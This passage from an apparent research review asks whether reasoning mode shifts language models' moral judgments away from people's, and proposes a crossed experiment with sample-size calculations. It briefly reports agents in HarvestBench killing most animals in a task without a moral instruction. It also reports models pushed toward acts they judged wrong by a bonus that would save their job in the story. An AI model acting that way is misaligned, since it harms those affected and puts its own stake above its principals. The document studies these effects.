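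In one set of cases, the models rated Patient B's responsibility on a five-point scale. Thinking raised the average rating by 0.36 points for the disease and by 0.56 for missing out on the transplant, which brought the models closer to people. Across all the configurations in the study, the average rating for missing out on the transplant was 3.23 without reasoning and 3.55 with it, compared with 3.56 among people.

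In a second set, Patient B had given up the habit and had the same medical prospects as Patient A. The model had to give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random. About 68% of people chose A and only 3% chose B. The models mostly chose to decide at random, and thinking raised the rate of that choice from 81.5% to 88.0%.

So reasoning brought the models' judgments closer to people's about blame, but moved them further from people's about the consequences of blame. A general decline in moral competence would not predict both changes. They are easier to explain if the models treat responsibility and fair allocation as separate questions and reasoning strengthens that separation.

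The evidence for the second change, however, comes mostly from two of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of choosing Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so their rates had little room to move further from people's.

The test format also contributed to the preference for random allocation. Each simulated participant answered a series of scenarios in one conversation. When the researchers asked every question separately, the share of random choices across all configurations fell from 83% to 64%.

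Hosseini and colleagues then examined 450 answers from five models in thinking mode, using reasoning traces where available and written explanations for the two GPT models. In 279 of them, the model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chosen at random. Of these, 97% acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as a reason to set it aside, so the models evidently had not overlooked what Patient B did. But the traces and explanations may be rationalisations of choices that had other causes. Without matching explanations from instant mode, they also can't show that thinking introduced the fairness principle.

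### Two models that barely moved

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how models respond when a dilemma emphasises a different moral consideration. Each dilemma sets a moral rule against a reason to break it. In one, for example, killing a gang's leader would save hostages. Other versions spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the victims relatives of the decision-maker.

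The researchers ran the main experiment with reasoning off and repeated it with reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B. The table shows how many percentage points each change to the dilemma added to the probability of breaking the rule.

| Change to the dilemma | GPT-5.1, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 5.3 → 6.2 | 17.5 → 11.6 |
| Suffering described | 3.7 → 3.1 | 6.8 → 6.3 |
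| Victims are family | 4.7 → 3.3 | 6.1 → 5.1 |

Most of the differences are tiny. In the original dilemmas, reasoning changed the average probability of breaking the rule by at most 1.6 points. The one larger change was that Qwen3-8B became less responsive to the benefits of breaking the rule, which goes against the idea that reasoning makes models more consequentialist.

These results carry some weight because each model answered every dilemma 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options, which reduces the response biases that Huang measured. The figures are averages, though, so large shifts in opposite directions on individual dilemmas could cancel out. The check also covers only two models. Together, these studies suggest that reasoning changes some models' positions on some dilemmas, but they don't show a general shift towards consequentialism.

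### First reactions or considered judgments

Even a clear change of position would be an error only relative to some standard. That standard could be what people say when asked, or their considered judgment, meaning what they would think after reflecting calmly on the facts.

First reactions can make bad labels. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A benchmark that used the most common first answer as its label would penalise a model for working out the right one. Moral labels could have the same fault if raters answered quickly and would change their minds after more thought.

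People who ask for moral advice usually want more than a forecast of strangers' first reactions. In the healthcare study, people's ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure hardly depended on whether the patient could have known that the habit was dangerous. The models' average rating fell from 5.07 to 2.08 on a seven-point scale when the patient had no access to that information. Unavoidable ignorance is a common excuse in both everyday morality and moral philosophy, so many of those raters might side with the models on reflection. (This difference appeared with and without reasoning, so it isn't an effect of thinking mode.)

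But the footbridge dilemma, unlike the bat-and-ball problem, has no provably correct answer. Thinking longer can produce better excuses as well as better judgments, and philosophers who have spent years on the dilemma still disagree about whether to push the stranger. Anyone who defends a reasoning model by appealing to considered judgment therefore needs evidence that people's views shift the same way when they reflect. Greene's claim that deliberation makes people more utilitarian, if true, would support this defense, but it doesn't show that most people would endorse pushing the stranger after reflection.

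Using people's actual answers as the standard is easiest to justify when a model's job is prediction. A reward model should predict which response users will choose. If users prefer the warmer of two replies and the model picks the more rigorous one, its prediction is wrong, even if that reply is better. Similarly, a hospital that wants to know how the public will react to a transplant policy needs to know what the public thinks now.

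Comparing models with people's actual answers also limits what developers can excuse. Without data on what people conclude after reflection, a developer could attribute any disagreement to the model's superior wisdom. People affected by a system's decisions may reasonably object to having their views replaced by a guess about what they ought to think. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by describing the gap between models and people without endorsing either side, since there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets a kidney.

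Part of the dispute comes from treating "Is this acceptable?" and "Would most people call this acceptable?" as the same question. They need separate scores, because a model can reject the majority's verdict and still predict it accurately. Ni and colleagues asked the second kind of question, so the poor predictions they found are errors even if the models held a different moral position. What people choose is the right standard for preference judgments, but people's immediate answers alone aren't enough to settle whether a model that disagrees with them on a moral question is mistaken.

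### Telling a principled shift from noise

If reasoning changes a model's moral principles, it should mostly change verdicts in cases where the principles conflict, and in a predictable direction. Suppose reasoning changes 12 verdicts on such cases. If each change were equally likely to go either way, there would be only about a 4% chance of ten or more going the same way.

That calculation doesn't work for a model that starts at an extreme. None of GPT-4o's answers favored pushing the stranger, so adding randomness could only make it look more utilitarian. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible, 53% of o3-mini's answers were yes, which is close to chance. The model's consistent answers about the lever are evidence against general randomness, but its answers about the footbridge could still be random.

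Reversing the numbers would separate the two explanations. A consequentialist model should refuse to push five people to save one, while a model answering at random would still say yes about half the time. A consequentialist model's support for pushing should also grow with the number of people saved, and it should stay the same when the wording changes but the moral facts do not. The drop in o3's support from 43% to 9% suggests it may fail this last test, unless it distinguishes between what is permissible and what someone should do.

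In the healthcare cases, models may simply prefer the neutral option. That preference would lead them to allocate randomly in every case, while a commitment to equal treatment would do so only when patients have equal claims. The earlier study *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models rarely chose to flip a coin when patients differed in features such as age, health or number of dependents, so their preference for chance seems to depend on how the patients differ. Repeating both kinds of case with thinking on and off would show whether reasoning makes models distinguish between them more sharply or just choose randomly more often.

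## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

Most results so far fit more than one explanation because the studies changed several things at once. To separate two explanations, an experimenter has to change something that should alter the result under only one of them.

In this section, the gap is a model's score in instant mode minus its score in thinking mode, in percentage points. A positive gap means that reasoning lowered agreement with people. The explanations give different answers to these questions:

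- Does the gap depend on how much room the model has? If cut-off answers cause it, it should vanish once every trace finishes, whereas overlong reasoning should do more harm with more room.
- Does it appear on items that divide people, or on items that are hard to work out?
- Did the judgment change, or only the record of it?
- Would a larger model of the same kind show it too?
- Does it take reasoning to produce the gap, or would any text of the same length do?

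### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the gap should change if each explanation accounted for all of it. A dagger marks a change that another explanation in the same row also predicts. A dash means no change, so explanations with a dash in the same row also make the same prediction.

| Change | Cut-off answers | Overlong reasoning | No single answer or unclear criteria | Question form or readout | Difficulty | Small model | New moral position |
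|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | Shrinks | Grows | – | – | – | – | – |
| Disputed items instead of agreed ones, equally difficult | – | – | Grows† | Grows† | – | – | Grows† |
| Stated criteria | – | – | Shrinks† | – | – | – | Shrinks† |
| Balanced question form | – | – | – | Shrinks | – | – | – |
| Probability readout | Shrinks† | – | – | Shrinks† | – | – | – |
| Larger model of the same family | Shrinks† | – | – | – | Shrinks† | Shrinks† | – |
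| Same-length filler instead of reasoning | – | Shrinks† | Shrinks† | – | Shrinks† | Shrinks† | Shrinks† |

Only two of the seven changes, the larger budget and the balanced question form, produce a change that points to one explanation.

The budget row assumes that most of the reasoning already fits in the smaller budget. If it doesn't, a change of moral position that takes many tokens to develop would look like overlong reasoning. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an effect that changed direction with more thinking. They tested whether models take "some boys play" to mean that not all boys play, as people usually would, or read it literally, which allows that all of them do. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 37.2 points more often after 128 tokens of thinking, 5.1 points more often after 512, and 21.8 points less often after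 1,024.

Three explanations predict a larger gap on disputed items. A pull towards "no" can tip a close call more easily than a clear one, and people often disagree where moral principles conflict. If the disputed items are also harder, their traces will tend to be longer, and the explanations based on cut-off answers and difficulty would also predict a larger gap, so the row holds difficulty constant.

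Stating the criteria helps both if they were unclear and if the model had adopted a different moral position, but two prompts can separate these explanations. The first only defines the terms, for example by specifying that "wrong" means the person deserves blame. This should help if the criteria were unclear. The second also specifies which principle takes priority, which should be necessary if the model understood the question but had adopted a different moral position.

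A stated rule alone can also change the verdict. Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scenarios in which following a written approval rule would let an absent third party suffer a loss. The model chose to break the rule and prevent the loss in 140 of 258 scenarios without reasoning and in 65 with it, though the two figures come from slightly different ways of reading the choice. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten scenarios by hand and would have broken the rule in nine. Adding criteria could therefore widen the gap if reasoning makes a model follow them more strictly than people would.

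A larger model may do better for reasons unrelated to its judgment. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), Qwen3-32B averaged 5,581 tokens per problem in thinking mode and Qwen3-8B averaged 7,066, so a tight token budget would cut off fewer of the larger model's answers. Comparing only two sizes can also mislead. In tests of Qwen3 models by Kou and colleagues, thinking reduced use of the everyday reading of "some" by 37.2 points in the 4B model, 28.2 in the 8B and 21.8 in the 14B, but by 51.3 in the 32B.

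### One crossed experiment

A crossed experiment tests every combination of several changes on the same items. Kou and colleagues came close to the design needed for moral questions. They kept each model's weights fixed, varied the amount of thinking, and read the answers in two ways. The experiment below extends their approach to moral judgments.

Before collecting any answers, the experimenter writes down the predictions, the rules for excluding answers and the smallest gap that would matter, say 3 points. Claiming that there is no gap then requires an equivalence test, in which the whole confidence interval for the gap must lie between −3 and +3. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because it may just come from too few items. Kou and colleagues set the same margin for words such as "good", which can suggest "not excellent", and only 2 of 42 models met it.

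**The experiment should use one checkpoint and test its thinking switch.** The model should have open weights, so that the experimenter can set the thinking budget and read token probabilities. Providers of hosted models sometimes ignore settings they have accepted. Althoubi reports that this happened in an earlier study when a provider was told to change a model's thinking mode. Comparing token counts in the two modes would reveal the problem.

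The experimenter must also decide how to turn thinking off, because the choice changes the measured effect. For Qwen3-8B, Kou and colleagues found that natural thinking lowered the everyday reading of "some" by 28.2 points compared with the model's own off setting, and by 39.7 points compared with a thinking block forced to be empty.

A group of people judges each scenario. The experimenter uses half of their answers to sort the scenarios into agreed and disputed, and the other half to set the reference labels. If the same answers were used for both, chance agreement would make some scenarios look more settled than they are. Ni and colleagues counted an item as disputed when at least a third of the answers were in the minority, and that cutoff would be reasonable here.

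Difficulty needs to be measured separately from disagreement. One option is to ask other people factual questions about each scenario, such as who knew what, and record how often they answer incorrectly. By this measure, a plain question about assisted dying might be easy even though people disagree about the answer. A long story about a nurse who gave the wrong dose because someone had forged the chart might be hard, even though nearly everyone who follows it excuses her.

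Disputed items need many raters, because with too few, a real accuracy gap on those items could seem to disappear. If 60% of people accept an act, the majority in a group of 15 will reject it about 21% of the time. If labels are wrong that often and the errors are independent of the model's answers, a true gap of 5 points will look like about 2.9 points, because 5 × (1 − 2 × 0.21) = 2.9.

One experiment has the model judge every item with thinking on and off, each at budgets of 1,024 and 16,000 tokens. If the prompt doesn't mention the budget, the experimenter can generate each answer once at 16,000 tokens and cut a copy at 1,024. Answers that finish within 1,024 tokens are then identical at both budgets, so any difference in results between the budgets comes entirely from longer answers.

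Two extra runs show how sensitive the test is. In a null test, the experimenter runs instant mode twice and compares the results to see how many verdicts change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. In a positive control, the experimenter makes a change that should certainly alter the verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson ordered five models to take the action that broke the norm, which raised the probability of that action by 50 to 62 points. This showed that the test could detect a change, so Reblitz-Richardson could interpret a result near zero on the real question as evidence that any effect was small.

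**The experimenter should read each answer twice.** First, a parser extracts the verdict from the text. Then the experimenter forces an answer after the trace and records which verdict the model gives the higher probability. Both readouts come from the same trace, so different reasoning can't explain a difference between them. The experimenter should also ask the questions in balanced forms, like the ones Huang used to separate a moral stance from a bias towards "yes" or "no".

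The form of the question can reverse the result. In yes/no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the everyday reading of "some" 21.2 points more often at the highest thinking setting than at the lowest. When Kou and colleagues offered three choices without yes or no, it chose that reading 5.1 points less often. (The new version also asked what follows from the sentence instead of what the speaker believes, so the answer format may not be the only cause.)

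The results include the share of answers that finished and the share that the parser could read for each combination of mode, budget and item group. An average over all items could hide a group with many missing answers. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B's thinking-mode outputs hit a 32,768-token limit 0.6% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 9.2% of the time on a harder set.

The same items can then serve for further conditions, including stated criteria, a larger model and same-length filler like Reblitz-Richardson's.

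### How many missing answers to tolerate

The two modes will rarely answer exactly the same share of items, so the experimenter needs to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept any difference if they like the result.

Althoubi's study of self-consistency (asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer) is a good example to follow. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, on five tests of mathematics and knowledge. Before checking how often the models gave a usable answer, Althoubi set a limit of 2 percentage points on the difference between the two modes, and all ten comparisons met it. The largest difference was on a competition mathematics test, where Qwen3-32B gave a usable answer 94.0% of the time with thinking and 96.0% without. The token limit stopped 7.9% of the thinking-mode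 outputs and 4.6% of the others.

Althoubi took the rule from Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), where attempts to test reasoning models show why it is needed. Qwen3.5-9B gave no answers with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and answered 59% of the time with a limit of 8,192. Each rate comes from only four to eight problems, but an accuracy score at the two lower limits would not have measured the model's ability.

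A 2-point limit on the difference in answer rates suited the mathematics test in Althoubi, where the effects were about 10 points or more. It is too loose for a gap of 3 points, because if missing answers count as wrong, a 2-point difference could by itself produce two-thirds of the gap. A limit of half a point would be more appropriate.

Even if both modes answer 92% of the items, the true accuracy gap could be 8 points larger or smaller than the measured one. The missing 8% may be different items in each mode, and the model might have got all of them right in one mode and none in the other. So the experimenter should also set a minimum answer rate, such as 99%, and if a mode falls short, raise the token budget rather than lower the minimum.

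### An invented example

Suppose the crossed experiment gives these results for one model, with equal numbers of agreed and disputed items. All the figures are invented.

| Budget | Readout | Gap on agreed items | Gap on disputed items | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Parsed verdict | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 16,000 | Parsed verdict | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 16,000 | Probability | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Raising the budget from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens reduces the overall gap from 8 points to 3, which is the average of a 1-point gap on agreed items and a 5-point gap on disputed ones. Switching to the probability readout reduces the gap on disputed items to 2 points, so the overall gap becomes (1 + 2)/2, or 1.5 points.

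The budget therefore accounts for 5 of the original 8 points and the readout for 1.5, leaving 1.5 unexplained. The unexplained part could come from any cause the experiment has not yet tested, such as a new moral position.

This division depends on the order of the corrections. If the experimenter had changed the readout first, while the budget was still 1,024 tokens, the gap might have fallen from 8 points to 4. The probability readout gets a verdict from every trace, including those that the limit cut off, so it would also recover some of the answers that a larger budget recovers.

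| | Parsed verdict | Probability readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 8 | 4 |
| 16,000 tokens | 3 | 1.5 |

If we change the readout first, it accounts for 4 points of the drop from 8 to 1.5, and the budget accounts for the other 2.5. If we change the budget first, the budget accounts for 5 points. The shares would be the same in either order only if the top right cell were 6.5, which would mean that the probability readout removed 1.5 points at both budgets.

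The two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other has been made. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.75 points for the budget and 2.75 for the readout, but hides the overlap. Publishing the results for all four combinations is more informative.

Interactions can be much larger than this. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether language-model agents will give something up to avoid driving over animals. When the prompt included a moral instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed 4.5% of the animals with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. Without the instruction, models killed more than 90% even with reasoning on, and turning reasoning off raised that by at most 8 percentage points. The instruction or reasoning alone therefore changes little, but together they save nearly all the animals, so an experiment that added them one at a time would attribute almost the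 whole effect to whichever it added second.

### How many items the experiment needs

Because both modes judge the same items, only the items on which they differ affect the gap. Give each item +1 if only instant mode matches the label, −1 if only thinking mode does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap, δ. If d is the share of items that the two modes answer differently, the variance of the scores is d − δ². For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of items is

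n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

With 15% of items answered differently and a gap of 3 points,

n = 2.8² × (0.15 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300.

In a typical result, only instant mode would match the label on 117 of the 1,300 items, and only thinking mode would match it on 78. The difference of 39 items is 3% of the total.

The 15% rate of change is an assumption. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that 3% to 30% of prompts changed safety label when thinking was on. The formula gives about 860 items for a 10% rate and 2,600 for a 30% rate. A small pilot would give a better estimate of the rate.

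Having both modes judge the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. If each mode judged a separate set and scored around 70%, the experiment would need about 3,750 items per mode. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and recommends reporting the differences between models with their standard errors.

Asking about the same dilemma again does not make up for having too few dilemmas. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. The same applies to rewordings of one scenario. Huang treated each dilemma as one unit when calculating the margins of error, so the main analysis had a sample size of 18 despite more than a million calls.

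In the invented example, an experiment with 1,300 items could detect the overall 3-point gap but would probably leave its causes uncertain. Detecting the unexplained 1.5 points would take about 5,200 items if the two modes still differ on 15% of items, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Showing that the gap is larger on disputed items (5 points) than on agreed ones (1 point) would take about 1,460 items of each kind, if the modes differ on 25% of disputed items and 5% of agreed ones.

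### What the design cannot separate

Both modes use the same trained weights, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning before the answer. If RLVR had made a model's moral judgments worse in both modes, the gap between the modes could still be zero.

Training can make models that start from the same weights respond differently to pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, share a base model. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far pressure, such as a bonus that would save the model's job in the story, pushed each model towards acts it judged wrong. The effect was 2.8 percentage points for Meta's model and 0.1 for Tulu 3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Both models answered immediately, so reasoning before the answer can't explain the difference. But their training recipes differ in data, method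 and prompt format, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

To isolate the effect of RLVR, an experimenter would train two copies of one base model, keeping the data and amount of training the same wherever possible, and add RLVR to only one. Both copies would then be tested with and without reasoning. If the RLVR copy did worse than the other even when it answered immediately, the training itself would be the likely cause. If it did worse only when it reasoned, the training would have changed how it reasons. Matched pairs of released models only approximate this comparison.

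A result from one checkpoint also can't be assumed to hold for all reasoning models. Kou and colleagues found that thinking made readings of "some" or "or" more literal in 30 of 40 open models and less literal in four. Someone who tested only one of those four would have reached the opposite conclusion, even with a carefully designed experiment.
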